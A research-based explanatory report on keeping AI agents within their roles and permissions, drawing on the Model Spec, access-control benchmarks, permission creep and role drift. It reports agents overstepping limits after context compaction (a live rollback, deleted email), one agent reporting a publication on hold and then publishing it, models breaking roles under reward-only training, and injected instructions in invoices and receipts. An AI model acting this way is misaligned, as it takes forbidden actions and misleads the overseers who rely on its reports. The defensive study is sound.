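4. User: here, the office manager's requests.
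5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, overrides the default against swearing.
6. No authority: tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message.

To decide what to follow, the model should collect the instructions in the Spec and in the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later message of the same rank replaces, and any that look like mistakes. A line in invoice 4417 ordering a second payment shouldn't count as an instruction, because it arrives in a tool message. The firm can make exceptions, such as a developer message that tells the bookkeeper to follow the invoice's directions about which reference number to quote.

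The ranking has no separate level for other agents, so the rank of an agent's message depends on how the harness delivers it. A reply from a supplier's agent has no authority if it comes through a tool, but it has the same rank as the office manager's request if the harness pastes it into a user message as plain text.

OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. The chain of command is now part of the section on the first value, faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Three of the changes that Mowshowitz lists affect agents with limited roles:

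- The model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or by taking an indirect route.
- It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test or simulation, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary.
- The rule about controlling and reporting side effects has moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it.

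Because of the last change, a firm that always wants the bookkeeper to report side effects should say so in its developer message, which outranks the office manager's requests.

### Why a label is a weak boundary

An operating system keeps a program's permissions where neither the program nor any file it reads can change them. A language model has no such protected place. It reads the labels, the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), any part of which can influence its output. It gives the invoice less weight than the developer message only because it was trained to.

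That training is incomplete. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. It can't cover every situation. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version.

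The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI describes the user label as covering both people's input and any other data a developer wants to provide, so a carelessly built harness can label an outsider's text as a user's request. A model that followed the chain of command perfectly would then obey the wrong party. Li and colleagues examined the harnesses of 12 widely used agents and found that all of them could put text from a less trusted source under a more trusted label.

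### The asker's role and the model's own

The chain of command ranks messages by source, but it doesn't establish what each person may see or do. The salesperson and the finance director both write under the user label. OpenAI notes that a model inside a customer's application can't determine whether it has a user separate from the developer. For the bookkeeper to treat the two people differently, the model has to be given the identity and permissions of whoever is asking.

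Studies often don't separate a model's ability to respect the asker's role from its ability to stay within its own. Suppose the salesperson, who can't open the ledger, asks a model working as the bookkeeper what a competitor pays for the same goods. A model that answers has ignored the asker's role. Now suppose the finance director, who may approve any payment, tells the bookkeeper to approve one. The bookkeeper may not approve payments, even at the director's request, so a model that complies has stepped outside its own role. A model could handle one request well and the other badly.

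There is more evidence about whether a model respects the asker's role than about whether it stays within its own. Mellafe Zuvic's tests of planted instructions and Jing's prompt-only baselines, both described earlier, come closer to measuring the latter.

### A test with database permissions

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respect the asker's role when handling questions about databases. The model receives a question in ordinary English and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The researchers took two collections of such questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles. One role could read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns of each table, and one very little. Together, the collections have 233 databases and about 55,000 questions paired with roles.

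A question counts as permitted if the asker's role covers every table and column needed to answer it. Otherwise the model should refuse. Klisura and colleagues compared three designs:

- Prompting: one model reads the policy, the asker's identity and the question, then writes the query or refuses.
- A separate check: one model writes the query without the policy, and a second model call compares the query with the policy.
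- Fine-tuning: further training on examples of permitted and forbidden questions, with the policy still in the prompt.

The table gives two error rates, calculated from the published precision and recall. The first is the share of forbidden questions that the system let through, and the second is the share of its refusals that were wrong. The prompted and checked systems had no worked examples. GPT-4o-mini did the checking for both models.

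| System | Spider: forbidden let through | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden let through | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, separate check | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 43.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B, separate check | 15.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
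| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

The separate check let through far fewer forbidden questions than prompting did, but results depended heavily on the checker. When Mistral-7B checked its own queries on Spider, it let through only 4.1 per cent of the forbidden questions, but about half of its refusals were wrong. Fine-tuning gave the best results on Spider, which the model had been trained on, but did much worse on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies.

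A quick test could easily miss some of the failures. Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. Others followed the limits on tables but overlooked a forbidden column within a permitted table.

Longer policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the short policies averaged 2,700 characters and the long ones 22,700. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with worked examples, let through 8.2 per cent of forbidden questions under short policies and 31.3 per cent under long ones. The design with a separate check let through 5.0 per cent under short policies and 2.6 per cent under long ones, but the share of its refusals that were wrong rose from 13.7 to 46.6 per cent.

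Klisura and colleagues interpret the separate check's results differently, reporting that its "leakage" reached 33 per cent under long policies. That figure can't be the share of forbidden questions let through if the checker refused 97.4 per cent of them. The leakage figures for the prompted and checked systems match the share of all questions each system wrongly refused, which suggests a labelling error. Long policies seem to have made the checker too strict.

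The researchers also tried OrgAccess, a set of workplace requests that a model must grant in full, grant in part or reject. The score, from 0 to 1, averages the model's performance on the three answers. On the hardest requests, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.195 when prompted and 0.253 with a separate check. Rules that allow partial access therefore seem much harder for a model to apply than a plain yes or no.

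None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the error rates probably overstate how often a current flagship model would fail. But in Jing's 2026 baselines, three recent models given only written instructions still permitted most dangerous operations, although that count treats asking for approval as permission.

A better model may not be the right way to enforce these rules. Klisura and colleagues produced the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared each question's tables and columns with the role's permissions. A firm with rules this clear can let the database enforce them and use the model only to write the query.

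### A separate adapter for each role

Other researchers have tried to put the boundary inside the network instead of describing it in the prompt. One way is to give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how the model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and B and A are 16 numbers wide, the adapter needs 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Adapters usually change several matrices in each of the model's layers.

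Klisura and colleagues used LoRA to train one adapter for all roles, but they describe two systems by others that divide adapters by access. PermLLM groups records that require the same credentials and trains the model separately on each group. AdapterSwap ties adapters to access levels and can combine them while the model runs. In the firm, a payroll adapter could contain what the model learned from personnel files, and the harness would load it only for people with access to those files.

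Withholding an adapter can be a stronger barrier than an instruction. If the original weights weren't trained on the personnel files, an instance without the payroll adapter can't reveal them from memory, however it is prompted. But the barrier covers only what the model learned in training. If a search tool puts a personnel file into the context, the model can still quote it.

The number of adapters also grows with the number of roles. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that this kind of fixed division scales poorly when an organisation has many roles and several levels within each. Overlapping access makes this worse, because ten groups of records have 1,023 possible combinations. Combining adapters as needed avoids training one for each combination, but somebody still has to keep an adapter for every group and update it when the records change.

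### Changing the model's internal representations

PERMIT is an attempt to control how a model uses sensitive text already in its context. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues gave two models the same medical questions with and without a description of the user's permissions, then subtracted one hidden state from the other to find what the description had changed.

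Different permissions produced distinct clusters of hidden states, and most of the variation lay in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation and 162 for 95 per cent.

PERMIT therefore works in a small space of 32 directions. At one layer of the network, it does the following:

1. It projects the hidden state h into the small space, z = Rh. The matrix R is the same for every permission.
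2. It applies an adjustment that training has fitted to permission k, z′ = Wₖz + bₖ.
3. It converts the difference back and adds it to the original, h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z).

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. When it was too low, the model still leaked restricted information, and when it was too high, the model also withheld permitted information. A value of about 0.5 gave the best balance.

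Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 documents for four kinds of hospital staff. They defined four permission levels for each kind of staff. At the lowest level, the model should give only a general statement about a patient's visit, while at the highest it may also give names and contact details. The quality score (F1) in the table measures how closely an answer matches the permitted facts, and leakage is the share of answers containing any restricted text.

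| Method | LLaMA3.1-8B: quality | LLaMA3.1-8B: leakage | Qwen2.5-7B: quality | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 0.853 | 96.8% | 0.773 | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.832 | 9.0% | 0.538 | 42.2% |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 0.616 | 1.0% | 0.617 | 17.7% |
| PERMIT | 0.828 | 0.0% | 0.804 | 2.5% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 18 per cent in F1 is relative to ControlNet. Compared with putting the rules in the prompt, PERMIT gave slightly worse answers on LLaMA and much better ones on Qwen, and it leaked less on both. The leakage measure is incomplete, because it counts only exact matches with restricted text and misses paraphrases and hints.

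The researchers then tried requests that told LLaMA to ignore its rules or to act as if the user were an administrator. Leakage was 14.0 per cent with rules in the prompt and 1.0 per cent with PERMIT. One reason may be that software outside the model selects the adjustment for each user, so a user who claims to be an administrator doesn't get an administrator's adjustment.

PERMIT also needs far less storage than adapters when there are many roles. For LLaMA, the shared matrix R has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and each permission adds only 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056. A hundred permissions would need about 237,000 numbers, compared with about 13 million for a hundred LoRA adapters of the size described above, even if each adapter changed only one weight matrix.

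Besides storage, each permission level needs examples of correct answers, and Sun and colleagues had about 3,000 for each. They did not test whether quality drops with hundreds of permissions, or what happens when one person holds two roles. They assume that the system already knows the user's permissions. They offer no formal guarantee, and present PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control.

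The firm in the example couldn't install PERMIT by itself, because it rents its model and PERMIT has to change hidden states on the provider's computers. PERMIT also addresses only what a model reveals to the person asking, so its results don't show whether a similar adjustment would stop a bookkeeper from trying to approve a payment.

### What role-keeping adds to an outside check

A model that keeps to its role makes fewer forbidden attempts for the enforcement point to catch. If a bookkeeper attempts 20 forbidden payments in 1,000 tasks and the enforcement point misses 5 per cent of them, one gets through on average. If it attempts only four, the expected number falls to 0.2, provided those attempts are no harder to catch. The choice of model can make a real difference. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the flagship models attempted the planted action about a third as often as the low-cost ones.

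Fewer attempts also mean fewer interruptions, because each blocked payment leaves a task unfinished and somebody may have to find out why. If blocked attempts are rare, each one is a clearer sign that something is wrong, such as a planted instruction or a badly written task.

The model can also use judgement where the rules have a gap. Suppose the finance director asks the bookkeeper to pay a €3,000 invoice, nobody has set a narrower limit for the task, and the payment system checks each payment separately rather than the total for the invoice. Two payments of €1,500 would each pass the bookkeeper's €2,000 check, and no other limit would stop them. A model that understood the purpose of the €2,000 limit would propose the full payment for approval instead of splitting it. OpenAI asks for this kind of behaviour in its new guidance against indirect ways of getting round restrictions.

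OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. But that judgement can be wrong, or an attacker can influence it. OpenAI also wants the model to raise concerns without replacing a person's decision with its own view of what they really want. The firm can use the model's judgement most safely by letting the bookkeeper hold back a payment and ask about it, but never letting it make a payment that the enforcement point would refuse.

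## Role drift when an agent is reused, runs long or is retrained

Role drift is a gap that grows over time between an agent's role and either its permissions or its behaviour. An inbox assistant that gains access to customer accounts has drifted in its permissions, even if it never opens those accounts. Behaviour can also drift while permissions stay the same, as when a reviewer starts planning payments.

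*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures. In 56 of them, an agent drifted from its role or from what the user currently wanted. In another 44, authority that a user had granted for one purpose spread to other activities without further permission. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines failures that users reported. Agents acted outside the scope of the task in 7.5 per cent of cases and went beyond their role in 0.8 per cent. One user wanted advice on a document, but the agent started rewriting it. Such collections contain only failures that somebody noticed, and people can easily overlook permissions an agent doesn't need until it uses them.

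Drift has at least four causes: reuse, lost context, imitation of other agents and further training.

### Rights that outlast the job

Suppose the firm keeps giving its inbox assistant new jobs under the same role identity. Each time, somebody adds the rights the new job needs without removing the old ones.

| Job | Rights it needs | Rights held | Rights needed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
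| Draft replies | Read mail, read address book, save drafts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Arrange meetings | Read address book, read calendars, create calendar entries | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Remind late payers | Read address book, read customer accounts, send mail | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Update suppliers' phone numbers | Read mail, read supplier contacts, change supplier contacts | 9 | 3 | 6 |

After three reassignments, the assistant has nine permissions but needs only three. The firm had a good reason to grant each one, but the combination is dangerous. The assistant is again reading email from strangers, and it can now access customer accounts and send messages. An instruction planted in an email could make it send account data to an outsider, which it could not have done in its first job.

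According to AWS, this commonly happens when an agent's request fails with an access-denied error and staff widen its permissions without asking whether the request fitted its purpose. Each change is small, so no single review catches the accumulation. Many organisations also review agents only once a year or after an incident, as they do employees, although an agent's tools and prompts can change much faster than a person's job.

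Few researchers have studied how to take permissions away from agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, and found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while the agent is running or let them expire with age. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid the problem because their permissions reset.

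### Counting the rights left over

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the accumulation by counting the rights that an agent could use at each step of a task but doesn't need for that step. In its simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each of these three steps needs one right.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Left over after use |
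|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three rights at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Add each right when needed, remove none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grant each right for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding rights only when needed halves the total, but it doesn't reduce the number left over after use. The same happened in 12 longer workflows, where agents given every right for the task at the start averaged a total of 26, and agents given rights as they needed them averaged 13. In both cases, 13 of the total came from rights the agent had finished with. Giving agents every right in the field of work raised the total to about 117, but these leftover rights still accounted for only 13. A firm therefore needs both a narrow initial grant and a way for rights to expire, because a narrow grant doesn't remove rights after use, and expiry after use doesn't remove rights the task never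 needed.

Yu and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen2 7B, read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved reply was sent, a delivery receipt included a planted request to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send that message in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed its assigned task in every run.

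The experiment shows how expiring permissions contain an attack, but not how often deployed agents keep permissions too long. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and based the expiring permissions on an exact list of what each step would need, which a real system would have to work out.

### Unused rights in practice

The best figures on deployed agents concern dormant ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run for 180, yet they kept their credentials and connections. Some may have been waiting for a quarterly job. Outsiders could start about one in four of the dormant agents through a web address that didn't verify who was calling, and 19 per cent of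 all the agents used keys that never expire.

Less direct evidence comes from people's permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that 2.4 million users of business applications used only 4 per cent of their permissions over 90 days. Agents often borrow people's accounts, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) also found, and so start with many permissions that employees don't use.

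Agents can also gain unnecessary powers from add-ons. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published "skills", packages that teach an agent to do a particular kind of task. It confirmed that 6,590, nearly 10 per cent, took actions beyond what the user's task required.

### A new identity, an expiry date or a review

The firm could retire the inbox assistant's identity at the end of each job and register a new one for the next. The agent updating phone numbers would then start with three rights instead of nine, and the firm could tell from the log which job each action belonged to. However, the firm would have more identities to manage, and each would need an owner to retire it so that it isn't forgotten when the job ends.

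Expiring grants don't depend on anybody remembering to remove them. The grant has to expire as well as the credential, because an agent can keep renewing a short-lived credential with the same rights for as long as its role includes them. For especially powerful operations, AWS recommends temporary rights that the system revokes automatically. Very short grants, like narrow task grants, can interrupt legitimate work.

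The firm can also compare the rights in its role table with those that appear in its logs and remove the unused ones. But AWS points out that reviewers may be unable to tell a right that an agent no longer needs from one it holds for a planned change. A right used only to close the year's accounts will also look unused for eleven months. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the company Syskit in which only 43 per cent of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

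*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes making permissions part of the agent's own planning. The planner would count a penalty for each unused right the agent holds, and could choose to release that right. Code outside the planner would guarantee that the right was removed. The paper cites tests in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases, so models don't reliably limit their own privileges without such a penalty.

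There is no agreed way to compare these remedies. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests should count wrongful refusals, delays and user burden as well as attacks prevented.

### Limits lost in a summary

An agent can drift from its role within a single job if the job is long enough. A model's context has a maximum length, so the harness of a long-running agent replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary usually records the goal, the progress and the remaining work, but it can omit a limit such as "wait for my approval" without seeming incomplete.

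Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens then. They gave five models ordinary office and technical tasks in a simulated environment with no attacker. In every task, the agent had a permitted way to finish, if only by reporting a problem and waiting. The researchers varied three things independently:

- whether the task was urgent;
- whether the summary left out the limits on the task; and
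- whether the agent had a tool that could carry out a forbidden action.

The 1,200 runs covered six kinds of task, five models and eight combinations, with five repetitions of each setup. A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something in the environment, so forbidden plans and blocked attempts didn't count.

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
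|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits left out | 0% | 55.0% |

Urgency had a smaller effect. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible, urgency raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent, though it fell slightly for one of the five models.

In ten more kinds of urgent task, agents without the limits lost control in 62 per cent of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30 per cent for hy4-preview to 92 per cent for minimax-m2.7. With the limits restored and everything else unchanged, no agent lost control in another 250 runs.

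Ying and colleagues tested whether summarising was itself harmful by comparing two kinds of summary in four of the ten tasks. Summaries that kept the limits led to no violations, while those that omitted them led to violations in 87 per cent of runs. The 87 per cent isn't typical, because these four tasks were among those with the highest violation rates. The difference still shows that the missing limits, rather than the shorter context, caused the violations.

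One task involved a failed software release. The operator told the agent to prepare a rollback but not to carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to report the problem and wait for the person in charge of the release. In two runs with the same model, the agent inspected the release and ran the check, which failed. In one run, the summary then included only the goal, the failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was available, and the agent changed the live system. In the other, the summary also included the operator's limits, and the agent asked the person in charge what to do.

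In a mailbox task, an agent deleted three messages after its summary lost the instruction to wait for confirmation. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes what seems to be a similar case from February 2026, in which an agent began deleting the real email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, after her instruction to wait apparently dropped out of its context.

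Ying and colleagues removed the limits from the summaries on purpose, so their rates don't show how often ordinary compaction drops the limits. Keeping the limits in context doesn't always work either. In the first six kinds of task, agents still broke them in 28 of the 300 runs where they were able to.

The harness can at least copy the limits word for word into each new context instead of leaving them to the summary. Withholding the tool for the forbidden action appears to be a stronger protection. In 600 runs without that tool (the column of zeros in the table), no agent lost control, whatever its summary omitted. Role permissions have the same effect, but they don't protect an instruction that exists only in words, such as "ask me before paying this supplier".

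Monitoring the agent's reports is a poor substitute. In another task, an agent reported that publication of some software was on hold, then published it on its next turn.

Drift can also come from what an agent retains. In 43 of the 56 cases of behavioural drift in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, material carried over from earlier exchanges moved the agent in directions the user had not requested.

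### Agents that take on each other's jobs

When several agents share a conversation, each one's context fills with the others' plans, findings and verdicts, while its own role description stays the same length. In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) suggest that this leads agents to imitate one another. In one of their examples, a verifier starts planning the next steps. In another, an agent whose job is to carry out decisions says it will mark a request as approved.

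The researchers score each message for four faults. Software first converts the message into a list of numbers representing its function. Each role has its own region in the space of such lists, which the researchers build from a description of the role and examples of suitable messages. The score is

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_speech + 0.75 D_contract

Here D_out measures how far the message lies outside its author's role, and D_leak measures how much of it lies in the regions of other roles. D_speech counts kinds of statement the role doesn't allow, such as an order from an agent that may only ask questions. D_contract counts broken rules and neglected duties.

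In a pilot, Maliha and colleagues labelled messages from two collections of multi-agent conversations as in role or drifted. Messages in role scored 0.36 on average, and drifted ones scored 1.47. D_out and D_leak rose together, with a correlation of 0.76, and the researchers conclude that drifting agents tend to move towards other agents' functions rather than drift at random. This is plausible, but some correlation would arise anyway, because other roles occupy part of the space outside any one role. The pilot also didn't test whether imitation causes the drift, which would require changing what agents could read of each other's messages.

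Agent Trajectory Control (ATC) corrects messages before other agents receive them. It scores a proposed message, calculates the closest version that fits the sending agent's role while limiting overlap with other roles, and has a model rewrite the message to match. Because ATC works on messages rather than the model's internal numbers, the firm could use it with a rented model.

The hardest test had 12 agents running on at least five model families. The table shows results on EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office workflows with permissions and approvals.

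| Method | Tasks completed | Messages in role | Average drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 67.4% | 0.41 |
| Fixed order of work | 66.8% | 78.2% | 0.29 |
| ATC | 76.4% | 93.5% | 0.11 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, ATC raised the success rate from 36.4 per cent with a fixed order of work to 44.2 per cent. When the researchers routed correct results through an agent with no authority to act on them, the completion rate was 68.4 per cent with ATC and 55.2 per cent with the fixed order. In the ordinary office workflows, ATC added about four seconds to an average run of 28.5 seconds.

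The gains in completed tasks are the strongest evidence. ATC uses the drift score to correct messages, so a lower score is unsurprising, and an automated judge decided which messages were in role. The published algorithm scores the rewritten message again but releases it whatever the result, so ATC is not an enforcement point.

Holding an agent to its role isn't always good for the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that kept rejecting correct answers because it put its own aim of admitting only answers beyond doubt ahead of the team's aim. Similarly, a reviewer in the firm could reject every invoice without leaving its role, but it would be useless.

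### Training that rewards only the final answer

Retraining can weaken a role even when every conversation is short. Developers often improve a system of several models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it is the same no matter which model did which part of the work.

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) studies this in two systems. In the first, one model writes a search query, a search program finds a passage in Wikipedia, and a reader answers yes or no. The reader's role is to rely on the passage, not on what it learned in earlier training. But the search sometimes returns the wrong passage, so answering from memory can earn more reward.

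The researchers altered passages to test whether the reader's answers depended on them. For example, when asked whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the reader should answer yes if the passage puts both in California and no if an altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada. During training, the share of altered passages that the reader followed fell from 0.86 to 0.54, close to the 0.506 expected from a reader that ignores the passage. (The paper's table of final results gives 0.589.) Over the same period, the system's accuracy on ordinary questions rose.

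In the second system, a decomposer splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a much weaker model, the solver, answers them. The decomposer sees the question and the relevant passages but is supposed to leave the answering to the solver. If the question is about the population of the country where Mount Everest stands, the decomposer should ask which country that is and then ask for "the population of #1", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. If it writes "the population of Nepal", it has done part of the solver's job. During training, the share of sub-questions containing such answers rose from 0.14 to 0.60, tripling in a single round after the fourth.

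### Role utility and the Role Anchor

Cao and colleagues wanted a measure of how much a role description still influences a model. They compare the model's predictions under that description, the role prompt, with its predictions under a neutral prompt that leaves out the role's restrictions. For the text so far, h, and a possible next token, v, the role utility is

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

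Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of". With invented numbers, the placeholder "#1" might be 60 per cent likely to come next under the role prompt and 30 per cent under the neutral prompt, so its role utility is log 2, or about 0.69. The answer, "Nepal", might be 10 per cent likely under the role prompt and 40 per cent under the neutral one, so its role utility is log 0.25, or about −1.39. If training made "Nepal" equally likely under both prompts, its role utility would be zero, and the role prompt would no longer discourage it.

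The Role Anchor is a penalty for changing this effect during training. At each position, it takes the five likeliest tokens and subtracts their average utility from each one's utility, which gives a centred value ū. It then compares these values with those of a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning:

L = average of (ū_now − ū_before)²

Training maximises the reward minus λL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the penalties for all the models with roles are added together. Centring matters because adding the same amount to every token's utility doesn't change the model's predictions. Without centring, the penalty could hinder ordinary improvement that leaves the role intact. The model's predictions can still change a lot, as long as the role prompt keeps pushing them in the same directions and about as strongly as before.

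The method assumes that the role prompt worked before training, and Cao and colleagues checked this. The original decomposer put answers in 13 per cent of its sub-questions under the role prompt and 21 per cent under the neutral one, so the prompt had a modest effect.

| After training | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: accuracy of the system | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader: follows altered evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
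| Reader: accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Decomposer: accuracy of the system | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer: sub-questions containing the answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The reader lost some accuracy and went back to following the evidence. The decomposer lost much more accuracy. Training on reward alone had raised its system's accuracy by 0.310, but with the Role Anchor the gain was only 0.057. Averaged over three training runs, 86 per cent of the apparent gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 percentage points between runs.

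Cao and colleagues treat the lost gain as the part of the improvement that came from breaking the role. This is probably right for most of the lost gain, since the solver was too weak to improve much, but the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. The researchers argue against this by comparing successive changes to the model's weights. Without the penalty, the changes to the decomposer followed a consistent direction. With it, they were almost as unrelated as random changes, which could mean either that no legitimate improvement was available or that the penalty prevented it. The results for the reader model support their argument better, because its changes kept some common direction while the part that led to drift disappeared.

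### If drift makes the system more accurate

Cao and colleagues argue that designers have reason to object to the drift even though the drifted systems gave more correct answers, because designers divide the work for reasons the accuracy score doesn't measure. A reader that answers from memory keeps giving old answers after the documents change, and it leaves the search program with no purpose. A decomposer that answers its own questions prevents the firm from sharing the work among several cheap solvers or checking the reasoning step by step.

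The reply is convincing for the reader, because organisations connect models to documents so that new information will replace old. For the decomposer, it depends on whether anyone needs the division of labour. If only the final answer matters, the designers could give the whole job to the stronger model. But they shouldn't keep both roles in the design and assume that the solver's work is an independent part of the answer.

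The Role Anchor requires access to the model's weights and exact token probabilities, so a firm that rents its model would have to rely on the provider or on its own tests.

### What the enforcement point catches

An enforcement point can stop drift only when the drift leads to a forbidden action. The table applies this to the firm.

| Cause of drift | What the agent does | What the enforcement point does |
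|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The inbox assistant sends out customer accounts, using rights from an old job | Refuses if it checks the current task; allows if it checks only the role's rights |
| Lost context | The bookkeeper pays €3,000 after its summary drops the limit | Refuses, because the limit is also in the code |
| Lost context | The bookkeeper pays €640 without asking the office manager, as she had requested | Allows, unless somebody recorded her request as a condition of the grant |
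| Imitation | The reviewer tells the bookkeeper how to rewrite a rejected payment | Has nothing to decide, because a message isn't a payment |
| Imitation | The reviewer tries to alter the payment itself | Refuses |
| Training | The bookkeeper pays last month's price from memory instead of reading the invoice | Allows, if the amount and supplier are within the limits |

Even an enforcement point that would refuse the final action doesn't reveal that unused rights are accumulating. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about agents that gather access over a series of calls. Every call is authorised, so a system that checks calls one at a time doesn't detect the growth. Detecting it requires regularly comparing each agent's rights with those its current job needs.

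The bookkeeper's reliance on memory is harder to find, because its rights, calls and log entries all look normal. The firm could use the method Cao and colleagues used on their reader. In a test system with no access to real money, the firm could change the amount on a copy of a familiar invoice from €640 to €460 and check which amount the bookkeeper proposes to pay. Repeating the test after every change of model or prompt would show whether the bookkeeper still takes its figures from the invoice.

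## Whether roles that share one model can check each other

An enforcement point lets through any payment that fits its rules, even if the amount is wrong. The firm therefore lets the bookkeeper only propose payments above €2,000, and the reviewer decides whether to approve them. Jing traces this rule, called separation of duties, to accounting and notes that NIST's catalogue of security controls includes it. Jing also cites Microsoft guidance that applies it to agents, with one agent preparing a financial transaction and another validating it.

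When both parties are people, the rule relies on them having different minds. They have usually learned the work separately, so they tend to make different mistakes, and the approver may know something the other doesn't, such as that the goods never arrived.

The bookkeeper and the reviewer have separate credentials and contexts, but they learned the work in the same training. How much a second judgement from the same weights is worth depends on what has gone wrong:

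- Both instances may make the same honest mistake, such as reading €29.50 as €2,950.
- One misleading document, such as a forged invoice, may fool both.
- The instances may act together to get a payment through against the firm's wishes.

### The same honest mistake

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail on the same task. The agents did small retail and financial jobs, called missions, such as totalling an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code, rather than a model, scored the results. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second, and each had its own requirements to meet. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on one of three models, with 6,000 missions for each of the three.

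| Second agent's model | Both failed, out of missions where either failed | Both failed, out of missions where the first failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90.0% | 92.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, from the same vendor | 73.6% | 97.2% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, from another vendor | 79.5% | 87.3% | 107 |

When both agents ran on the same model, one failed on 39.4 per cent of missions and the other on 37.2 per cent. Both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures had been independent.

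The odds ratio measures how strongly the two agents' failures are associated, and it would be 1 if they were independent. Unlike the first column of percentages, it isn't distorted when one agent fails more often than the other. Switching to a different model lowered it significantly. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference, but one substitute of each kind is too few to show whether vendors matter in general.

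The second column of percentages shows how often the reviewer also fails when the bookkeeper has failed, which is what the firm most needs to know. A different model is not a better checker if it can't do the job. The weaker Ministral failed on half of all missions, so it did worse in that column than a second copy of Mistral Small.

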